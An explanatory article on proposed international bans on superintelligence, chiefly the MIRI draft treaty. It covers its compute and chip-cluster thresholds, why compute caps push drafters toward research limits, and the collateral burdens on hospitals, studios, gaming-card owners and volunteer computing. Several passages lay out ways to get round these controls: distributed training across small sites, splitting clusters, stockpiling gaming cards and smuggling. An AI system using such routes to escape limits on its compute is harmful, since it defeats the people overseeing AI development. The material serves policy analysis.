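# Collateral Restrictions of an AI Prohibition on Computing Hardware, Research and Open Science

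## What a ban on advanced AI would restrict

An AI prohibition is a legally binding ban on developing artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a stated level, together with the controls that enforce it. Current proposals mostly target superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks. No country has enacted such a ban, but several groups have drafted one, in some cases as a full treaty. Their drafts would limit how many specialised chips anyone may hold without supervision and how much computation anyone may use to build an AI model. Some would also limit what machine-learning research anyone may do or publish.

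A ban on advanced AI would target AI companies, but its rules would also apply to university laboratories, cloud customers, scientists who use machine learning in other fields, and programmers who share their work freely. A *collateral restriction* is a limit that a prohibition places on activity it does not aim to stop.

### Why some people want a ban

An automated process builds a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Supporters of a ban conclude that a company could build a system more capable than people without knowing how to give it safe goals or how to stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that the result could be human extinction, and that even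 a 10% chance of this would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which the paper cites, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) adds that other dangers, including extreme concentration of power and war between rival states, would remain even if developers learned to control such systems.

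Experts disagree widely about these probabilities, and no experiment can settle them in advance. Supporters of a ban treat that uncertainty as a reason to stop early, and they argue that every country must stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The ban would therefore take the form of a treaty, with inspections because governments that distrust each other will want to check compliance for themselves.

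The drafts limit the chips used to train AI models. A law that simply forbade dangerous models would be hard to apply, because no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Chips are easier to control than software because they have to be physically shipped across borders and few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates about 90% of the advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to that process. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats this narrow supply chain as a significant source of leverage.

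Computation is only a rough guide to danger. Aguirre, who favours a cap, calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that definitions based on computation may not last, because newer designs need less of it. A ban might therefore extend to research as well, since a fixed limit on computation permits more capable models every year if methods keep improving.

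### Training, inference and the units

*Training* sets the numbers in a model, called its parameters. *Inference* is running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. *Post-training* is further training of an existing model. A hospital might do this to adapt a general language model to its own records.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form of scientific notation. The drafts contain limits on both the size of a job, measured in total FLOP, and the speed of the hardware, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the two are easy to confuse.

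Computing hardware is usually measured against NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Equipment with the same capacity counts as one H100-equivalent, whoever made it. At that speed, a training run of 10^24 operations (FLOP) would take one H100 about 32 years, or a thousand of them about 12 days. Real training takes longer because chips run below their rated maximum. A run of this size is therefore practical only with many chips, which is why people drafting limits on the size of training runs also count chips.

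### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposed text of a ban comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. The team published it in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026. Under the first article of the proposed text, each party would agree not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent activity within its borders that materially advances toward it. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI models.

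The draft turns this purpose into four numerical limits.

| Activity | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training below those bans | Above 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Holding a connected set of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and a monitored facility |

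The separate limit on post-training addresses models already in circulation. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many for anyone to download. No authority could recall the downloaded copies, so the draft restricts large modifications to them.

The chip limit, which also covers memory and network speed, supports the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner of unmonitored chips could therefore cross the approval threshold in about a week but would find it impractical to break the outright ban on new models. The post-training ban is less well protected, because the same chips at the same speed would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days.

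A developer who wants to train above 10^22 FLOP must first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then consent in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The draft also allows written exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which can cover even runs above 10^24 FLOP.

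Two bodies would govern the system. The Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, an agency of specialists under a Director-General, would track chips, review training runs and decide which research to restrict, subject to a veto by any Council member. The Director-General could change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. A laboratory buying equipment for five years of work would therefore have to plan around limits that could change at short notice.

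The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A company that trained an oversized customer-service model without permission would therefore be in the same legal position as one openly pursuing superintelligence, even if its intentions were good. The presumption means inspectors would not have to prove intent, and it is one of the clearest cases in which the draft sacrifices precision to make enforcement easier.

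The draft leaves people largely free to run AI models (inference) because its drafters judged in August 2025 that running the models of the time did not obviously help anyone create superintelligence. They accept that models able to automate much of AI development would call for controls on inference too, and that such controls would be more invasive. A ban that begins later may therefore require supervising more people.

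### Proposals with other limits

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP, the same threshold that the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues set two years later, with regulation from 10^21. Miotti's treaty, however, forbids possessing and using models above the threshold as well as developing them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would let its users keep running it, while Miotti's text appears to require them to give it up. It is uncertain whether Miotti's ban would cover R1, because the treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, while developers commonly train with shorter ones, and it gives no rule for converting between them. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever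 is higher.

Aguirre would start with a far looser cap of 10^27 FLOP and would also limit the speed of running models to 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Developers would report models above 10^25 FLOP. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* describe how chips could enforce these limits. Any tightly connected cluster faster than 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to continue computing.

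ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group, proposes both licences and bans on particular capabilities. Developers would need a licence to train models using more than 10^25 FLOP, and data centres would need one if their capacity exceeded 10^17 FLOP/s. The proposal would also ban AI of any size that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

| Proposal | Oversight of training from | Training ban | Hardware rules from |
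|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | "Large concentrations", no figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | Set by capability | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The conversions into H100s are based on the chip's 16-bit speed. A university with a cluster of 200 H100s would have to place it under international monitoring under the MIRI draft, and would need a licence under ControlAI's plan. Aguirre's hardware checks would not apply to it. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

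A proposal with a higher compute threshold can still be more restrictive, because the proposals count computation differently. Keep the Future Human includes the computation used to train the original model in an adapted model's total. Suppose a researcher uses 10^21 FLOP to adapt a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The total exceeds that proposal's reporting threshold. The MIRI draft counts only the computation used for the adaptation, so the researcher needs no approval under it.

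Other texts set a goal but leave the limits for later, or treat them as one part of a larger plan. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. *A Narrow Path* proposes national measures meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, followed by international institutions to keep the arrangement stable. Aguirre endorses that plan and describes it as more centralised than his own, since all frontier development would go through a single international entity. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals since 2023, recommends a treaty that requires oversight above a computation threshold.

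### The legal position in October 2026

All of these bans remain proposals. Some binding AI law uses training computation, but to trigger duties rather than to forbid development. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) describes European Union and United States measures that imposed reporting, evaluation and incident-monitoring requirements on models above such thresholds. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is in force but, as Aguirre complains, does not stop anyone from developing superintelligence. The US government has since rescinded its requirement, a 2023 executive order that covered models above 10^26 FLOP. The successor, Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, is formally voluntary. Developers may submit unreleased models for assessment of their cyber capabilities and give the government up to thirty days of early access. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework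 for Frontier AI*, a newsletter article, officials had used the arrangement within weeks to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this the functional equivalent of licensing. Even so, it applies to the release of models, not to their training or the underlying research.

### What counts as a collateral restriction

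A ban on advanced AI can restrict even work that it permits. Suppose a hospital owns 24 H100s and trains small models to read medical scans. The MIRI draft expressly permits this research, but because the hospital holds more than 16 H100-equivalents, it must either register the chips and accept monitoring, or move them to another site and work remotely. These requirements are a collateral restriction. They are separate from the administrative costs of enforcement, such as the salaries of the inspectors who check the chips, and from the forgone benefits of the forbidden AI, such as a superintelligent system that might one day have read the scans better than any doctor.

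Any ban that works gives up the benefits of the AI it prevents, while better monitoring technology can make inspections less expensive. Collateral restrictions, however, depend on how the drafters define what the ban covers. An exemption or a more exact definition may remove one of these restrictions without weakening the ban, although it may also create a way to evade it. Delays can be restrictions too, since waiting a month for two governments to approve a harmless training run limits a laboratory's work even if they always approve.

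Which restrictions count as collateral is disputed. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with present methods, and because they wanted a margin in case methods improve. Some models above the threshold would presumably be harmless too. Banning those is collateral if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, but a supporter can fairly answer that nobody knows in advance which models are harmless, and that the ban works partly because of the margin. For research, Scher and colleagues hope for negligible collateral damage outside AI, but accept that restrictions within the field may have to be somewhat broad.

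## Why a limit on computing power leads to limits on research

A treaty could in principle limit chips and training runs and leave research alone. Scher and colleagues regard restricting research as "normally a bad idea", but they included it in the MIRI draft because they expect a limit on computation to fail without it. Their argument has four steps:

1. The capability of an AI model depends on how much computation developers use to train it and on how good their methods are.
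2. Methods keep improving, so developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability.
3. A fixed limit on computation therefore permits more capable models every year.
4. To hold capability at a chosen level, governments must either keep lowering the limit, until it covers home computers, or restrict research so that methods stop improving.

Few researchers dispute that both computation and methods matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data as a third input, but most estimates of progress in methods already include better data, because it also lets developers reach the same result with less computation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, suggests that better data may account for most of that progress. A research limit that ignored data preparation could therefore miss the largest source of progress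 in methods.

Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. If improvement were steady, governments would have time to see that a limit was becoming too loose, but they might have little warning of another jump that size. A completely different way of building AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

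### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress* means better methods that reduce the computation needed to reach a given AI capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, with a threefold reduction each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to 60-fold, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Much of that spread arises because researchers have measured different things.

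The MIRI draft's figure of 3 comes from work by Epoch AI researchers on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on a common scale and estimates a rate of about 6 times a year. Its main analysis leaves out models made by *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The highest figures come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), which includes distilled models and some of the gains from post-training. For each of several capability levels, Scher identified the models that reached it with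 less computation than any earlier model, and measured how quickly the computation needed fell. The median rate was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by his judgement was about 60.

The average is unreliable because one capability level showed an implausible fall of about 30,000-fold a year. When a reader objected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Scher removed them and got an average of 44 and an unchanged median of 16. His forecast is a 20-fold improvement each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10 for all training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. A severalfold improvement each year therefore seems likely, but nobody knows the rate well enough to base a treaty limit on it.

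Scher's figures also measure how quickly other developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. Distillation makes this much easier, because a strong model can produce training data for a weaker one. Under a ban, developers could use distillation to bring small models up to the level of existing ones, which the MIRI draft treats as safe to use, but they would need other advances to go beyond that level. The figure of 60 is therefore a poor guide to how quickly small computers could become able to train something new and dangerous.

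### When the limit would reach a home computer

The 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored can perform about 15,800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This is about 38 times the capacity of a top gaming card, which can perform a little over 400 trillion. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, governments would have to divide the limit by *g* each year to hold constant the capability that someone could reach on unmonitored chips. The limit would fall to the capacity of a single gaming card after log(38)/log(*g*) years.

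| Improvement per year | What the rate measures | Time until the limit reaches one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | Capability across many tests, without distilled models | 2.0 years |
| 10 times | Best guess for all training | 1.6 years |
| 16 times | Catching up, median | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | Catching up, weighted average | 0.9 years |

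This calculation assumes that 16 H100s is the right limit on the first day, that methods keep improving at the same rate during the ban, and that small training runs benefit as much as large ones. A ban would probably slow research by ending the large commercial projects that pay for much of it, so the real dates could be later. The comparison also ignores that a gaming card has much less memory than a cluster of H100s. But hardware improves too, and if gaming cards became 1.3 times faster each year, in line with the historical trend in computing power per dollar, the 3.3 years would shrink to 2.7.

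Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. The alternative is to leave the limits where they are and accept what they permit. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about six years would produce a model as capable as a run of 10^27 FLOP would today. The strict training ban in the MIRI draft would then permit roughly what Aguirre's much looser cap permits now. Unmonitored chips would also become more useful. A project that takes 16 H100s two years today would take them about 81 days after two years of such progress.

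The draft's list of approved techniques would slow this drift without forbidding any research, because a laboratory that found a better method could not lawfully use it in a large run until the authorities approved it. But the list does not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of that size would match a present-day run of 10^24 FLOP after about four years. People training in secret would also ignore the list.

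### How much computing power researchers need

If researchers needed large clusters to discover better methods, a limit on chips would slow research automatically. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests that premise against 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and later co-wrote its draft agreement, added up the computation used in the experiments in each innovation's original publication. He also recorded the capacity of the hardware where the publication gave enough detail.

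The computing requirements were often modest. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/250 of the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. Its models were trained on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

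Barnett then estimated how many of the innovations a cap on computation would have ruled out. A limit of 8 H100s, half of what the MIRI draft allows without monitoring, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His estimates probably understate the computation that researchers actually used. Publications leave out most failed experiments and rarely include the later work that confirms a method on large models. He also had no data on the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and he did not study post-training. But researchers under a cap would economise, so they may need less computation than they used when chips were plentiful. Counting innovations is also a crude measure, because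 it gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer.

The share of future research that fits under a cap of 8 H100s may be smaller than the historical half. Older research fits easily because older chips were slow. Among innovations with measurable computation, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the hardware capacity that researchers used grew by a factor of about 2.1. If those trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might slow progress. However, the trend partly reflects the growing supply of chips, so new ideas may not require so many.

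### Whether a hardware limit would be enough

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that hardware limits alone could restrain research. The researchers removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Including published estimates for improvements they could not test, the total gain in efficiency at small scale was less than 100-fold, whereas Epoch AI researchers had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

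Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the gap to methods that become more valuable as models grow. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, and found that the transformer's advantage rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they demanded better performance. They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, where they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against training data supplied 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on computation, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

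A cap could also prevent researchers from learning which methods work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that when a method's value changes with scale, researchers have to test it at several scales to learn that value. For example, an earlier version of the rule for balancing model size and data was wrong partly because its developers had relied on small models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A comment on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past innovations would not have happened if the price of computation had not fallen. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which halving the growth of computation also halves the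 growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

These findings weaken the case for research limits but do not remove it, because a ban meant to last for decades would face the same problem later. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1 times a year, and at that rate the falling limit would reach a single gaming card in about 4.9 years instead of 3.3. With the hundredfold gain at very small scale, about 1.5 times a year, it would take about nine years.

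The transformer also shows that discovering a method can take far less computation than benefiting from it. It accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, yet its inventors needed only one machine. A cap would have delayed the large models that showed its full value, but anyone who later broke the cap or trained after it ended could have used the published design.

There are also technical doubts. Epoch AI's essay notes that the experiments with LSTMs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. It also notes that AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily than methods that depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because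 computing budgets were growing. Under a cap, they would have reason to look for methods suited to small models, and those methods are the most likely to undermine the cap.

### Whether a short halt needs research limits

The case for restricting research is much weaker if a halt lasts only a few months. If the efficiency of methods triples every year, it increases about 1.7-fold in six months. If it grows 60-fold a year, the six-month increase is about 8-fold. Governments could allow for this by setting the computing limits lower at the start, without restricting research.

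To leave a margin for an eightfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, the drafters would have to cut the unmonitored limit from 16 H100s to 2, which would bring many more small laboratories under supervision. A single advance as large as the transformer would use up nearly all of that margin, although developers would need time to adopt it. A margin for ten years of progress would be impractical. If efficiency tripled every year, the starting limit would have to be about 1/1,500 of the capacity of one gaming card.

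Barnett's 2026 paper says that governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. It also rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method once others have learned it. Discoveries made during a short halt would therefore remain available afterwards. Governments that expected to extend the halt would have a reason to restrict research from the beginning, even though the first few months did not require it.

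Research limits might themselves work only for a time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models competition between large and small developers and finds that small ones eventually catch up unless shared progress in methods stops completely, though secrecy can slow them down. If AI systems could do the research, limits on human researchers would achieve far less, and any controls on inference would have to cover clusters too small to fall under today's proposed limits.

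## Gaming cards, home computers and small clusters

A graphics processor (GPU) draws the images in a computer game by doing thousands of simple calculations at once. AI models need much the same arithmetic, so a *consumer GPU*, the kind sold for personal computers, can also train and run them. Anyone drafting a ban has to decide how many of these GPUs a person, a studio or a laboratory may keep without supervision. The MIRI draft sets this limit by defining a *covered chip cluster*, a set of AI chips that must be kept in a monitored facility.

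### What makes a set of chips a covered cluster

Under the definition that Scher and colleagues propose, a set of AI chips becomes a covered cluster if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes (GB). Chips in different machines count together if any one of these conditions holds:

- the machines are in the same place;
- the connections between them add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s);
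- they work on jobs together over a network.

The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. They added the memory limit to hinder *distributed training*, in which developers train one model on chips at several sites over slow connections. In the usual methods, each site holds a complete copy of the model, so limiting each site's memory limits the size of the model.

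It is less clear which chips count. The draft defines an AI chip as one designed primarily for AI, which would leave out a gaming card. But it also lists GPUs as examples and adds that hardware built for other purposes may count if people can effectively repurpose it. A later annex would settle the matter. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and that inspectors should monitor any chips that can train or run AI once their total capacity passes the limit. On that reading gaming cards count, as the cases below assume.

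### From one gaming PC to a studio with forty cards

The RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, has 32 GB of memory. NVIDIA rates the card's 16-bit multiplication at 419 trillion operations per second when it adds up the results as 16-bit numbers, and 209.5 trillion when it adds them up as 32-bit numbers. Developers normally train AI models with the slower, more precise method.

A gaming PC with one such card has a fifth to two-fifths of the capacity of an H100, far below the cluster limit. At half its maximum 8-bit speed, the card would take nine to eighteen months to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training needs approval, so nobody would reach it by accident.

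Some games train AI models. NVIDIA describes a lighting technique called Neural Radiance Cache, which trains tiny neural networks on the player's graphics card while the game runs. This training fits the draft's broad definition of a training run but is much too small to need approval. A stricter rule against training on home computers would have to exempt it.

Larger collections of cards are harder to classify. The table shows how many cards of each type would exceed each limit, calculated from NVIDIA's specifications.

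| Card | Speed limit, 16-bit sums | Speed limit, 32-bit sums | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (24 GB) | 112 | 223 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 48 | 96 | 54 |
| RTX 5080 (16 GB) | 71 | 141 | 81 |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 38 | 76 | 41 |

Scher and colleagues do not specify which of the two speeds to use. Under the speed limit alone, a set of RTX 5090s would become a covered cluster at 38 or 76 cards, depending on the speed used. Exceeding the memory limit is also enough, and that happens at 41 cards, so the threshold is either 38 or 41. The lower number seems more likely. The draft also offers a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, which gives 38 if inspectors use the card's 4-bit speed.

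Whether a rendering studio with 40 of these cards would be covered depends on which speed is used. At the faster speed it has about 16.9 H100-equivalents and is covered. At the slower speed it has 8.5 and is not covered, since its 1,280 GB of memory equals the limit but does not exceed it. A university laboratory with 54 second-hand RTX 3090s would be covered because of its memory, even though the cards' combined speed is less than half the limit.

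Once covered, the studio would have to declare its cards. The drafters plan to move clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents into secure facilities, where owners would use them remotely. They do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. Remote use would suit a laboratory that trains models overnight better than a studio whose artists each need a card at their desk. Selling three cards might not exempt the studio, since governments would have to stop owners from breaking up a cluster to avoid the rules. The text allows 120 days to register every covered cluster, but in an appendix the drafters expect authorities to need two years to find those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Many small owners could therefore be in breach for months before anyone told them.

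The drafters argue that few individuals would be affected because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Gaming cards are a cheaper way to reach the same limit. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that high-end consumer GPUs offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-centre GPUs. If that ratio still holds, gaming cards costing about $80,000 to $170,000 in total would reach the limit, and many small businesses could afford them.

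The definition produces stranger results because it counts chips in the same place without requiring a shared owner or a working connection. A gaming café with 40 high-end PCs would be a covered cluster even if nobody ever used the machines together. So would a shop with 38 boxed cards in its stockroom, or a large apartment block whose residents owned that many between them. The drafters plainly did not intend this, since they wanted a limit that ordinary people would not break. They could exempt retail stock and count only chips under common control, but a group could evade an ownership test by registering the chips in one building under several names.

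### Desktops with large memory, and volunteers online

Some desktop computers have one large pool of memory that the main processor and the graphics processor share. A researcher who linked three such machines with 512 GB each to run a large published model at home would have 1,536 GB in total. This would exceed the memory limit if shared memory counts as "accelerator memory", which the draft does not define, even though the machines might have only a small fraction of the permitted speed.

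Memory is a better guide to computing power for data-centre chips. Five of the Blackwell Ultra GPUs that NVIDIA (2025) presented, with 288 GB each, would also exceed the memory limit, and at their 4-bit speed they amount to about 19 H100-equivalents. Applying the memory limit only above a minimum speed would exempt the researcher's desktops while still covering these chips. This would reduce security only a little, because very slow machines contribute little to a distributed training run.

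Volunteer computing is a more difficult case. In projects such as Folding@home, which simulates the behaviour of proteins, members of the public lend their home computers to scientists over the internet. Thirty-eight volunteers with an RTX 5090 each would form a covered cluster, because their cards work on jobs together. Moving those cards to a monitored facility would end the project. The 25 Gbit/s condition could also cover them, because it applies to the sum of all connections. Twenty-six homes with ordinary 1 Gbit/s lines might exceed it, even though the drafters set the figure above the speed of any single home connection.

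An exemption for volunteers would be risky because developers have already trained models in a similar way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, and research showing that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it once needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that if developers can pool small clusters, inspectors have to monitor those too.

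The draft's memory limit would not prevent training runs as large as those already achieved. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site needs about 160 GB to train a 10-billion-parameter model. Five RTX 5090s have that much. Barnett suggests that governments could respond to better distributed training by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that failed, they could lower the permitted cluster size, though he accepts that this would make monitoring more intrusive. A memory cap strict enough to exclude a 10-billion-parameter model would limit an owner to four RTX 5090s.

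No such cap is needed for models of that size today. Training one on a trillion words or word fragments takes roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which the draft would permit with approval. The danger would come from much larger models trained in the same way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Mueller's position, the most sceptical it covers, that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. That goes too far for the near future, since a large training run on home computers would still need thousands of participants, and somebody would probably notice. But enforcement might eventually involve that kind of control.

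### A limit of eight GPUs

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that inspired the MIRI draft, suggests that international monitoring might begin above "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024". This phrase is less precise than the draft's definition, and its effect depends on which GPU is meant. Eight H100s equal about 19 RTX 5090s in speed. But NVIDIA also announced its Blackwell data-centre chips in 2024 and rates them at 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. On the draft's speed-times-length measure, eight of them equal about 20 H100s, or 48 RTX 5090s. The proposal could therefore be twice as strict as the MIRI draft or slightly less strict. Scher and colleagues say that their own limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents.

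A limit based only on the number of GPUs would catch many harmless owners. In *A deep learning rig with 8 GPUs* (2023), a contributor to a mailing list for the Debian operating system suggested that two machines with eight consumer cards each could probably cover all the AMD models on which the project wanted to test its software. Even sixteen RTX 3090s are only about as fast as 2.3 H100s. *Building an Efficient GPU Server with NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090s/5090s* (Mascorro, 2025) describes a self-built server for training and running models locally. With eight RTX 5090s, it has about 3.4 H100-equivalents, so a limit of 8 H100-equivalents would allow its owner to have two such servers but not three.

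The book's online supplement argued that controls would have few side effects because an H100 is tens to thousands of times better at AI work than a standard computer, meaning a consumer CPU, the general-purpose processor in a PC. In an online discussion, a reader objected that the supplement should have compared the H100 with consumer GPUs, because their owners would reach the limit first.

A contributor who had helped write the passage replied that the comparison with GPUs might make more sense. He defended the comparison with ordinary computers as a way to gauge the burden of a treaty, because banning the best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", whereas banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. He guessed that an H100 was between 3 and 300 times better than most laptops at AI tasks, and probably less than 10 times better than a top consumer GPU. He expected a treaty to control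 desktop GPUs marketed for AI, though he held that view weakly and would leave the definition to a technical body. The critic answered that even in laptops most of the computing power is in the graphics processor, so a comparison with CPUs could not show how the policy would affect laptop owners.

The critic was right about the comparison. By NVIDIA's figures, an H100 is between 2.4 and 4.7 times as fast as an RTX 5090 and has two and a half times as much memory. The contributor's broader point is also correct, because a limit on clusters would affect almost no laptop owners. But his remark shows that at least one person close to the proposal would accept a ban on the best gaming cards, which goes further than the draft.

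### What export controls have done to gaming cards

The US already restricts exports of some gaming cards to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its licensing rules to chips that score at least 4,800 on the measure that the MIRI draft uses, speed times bit length. The RTX 4090, then NVIDIA's top gaming card, scores about 5,285. NVIDIA responded with the RTX 4090 D, a slower version for China, and later did the same with the RTX 5090.

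The rules treat gaming cards more leniently than data-centre chips. According to the IAPS study, exporters can use an exception for cards that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, if the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security agrees. Chinese buyers therefore have partial access to high-end cards, and some get them by smuggling.

To test whether this exception is a loophole, IAPS simulated how many gaming cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035. It found that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands, or even millions, though better enforcement might cut the number to about a third. Data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035, but the stockpile would still be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly. The stockpile would equal at most about a fifth of the AI computing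 power that IAPS expected China to produce for itself. The highest estimates assume that the United States would not react to enormous purchases, an assumption IAPS considers implausible.

That result means an AI prohibition cannot exempt all gaming hardware, because a GPT-4-sized training run is far above the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. But it does not show that governments should restrict individual cards. IAPS itself recommended keeping the distinction between consumer and data-centre chips for now, since manufacturers can design around any precise technical definition, as NVIDIA's cards for China illustrate.

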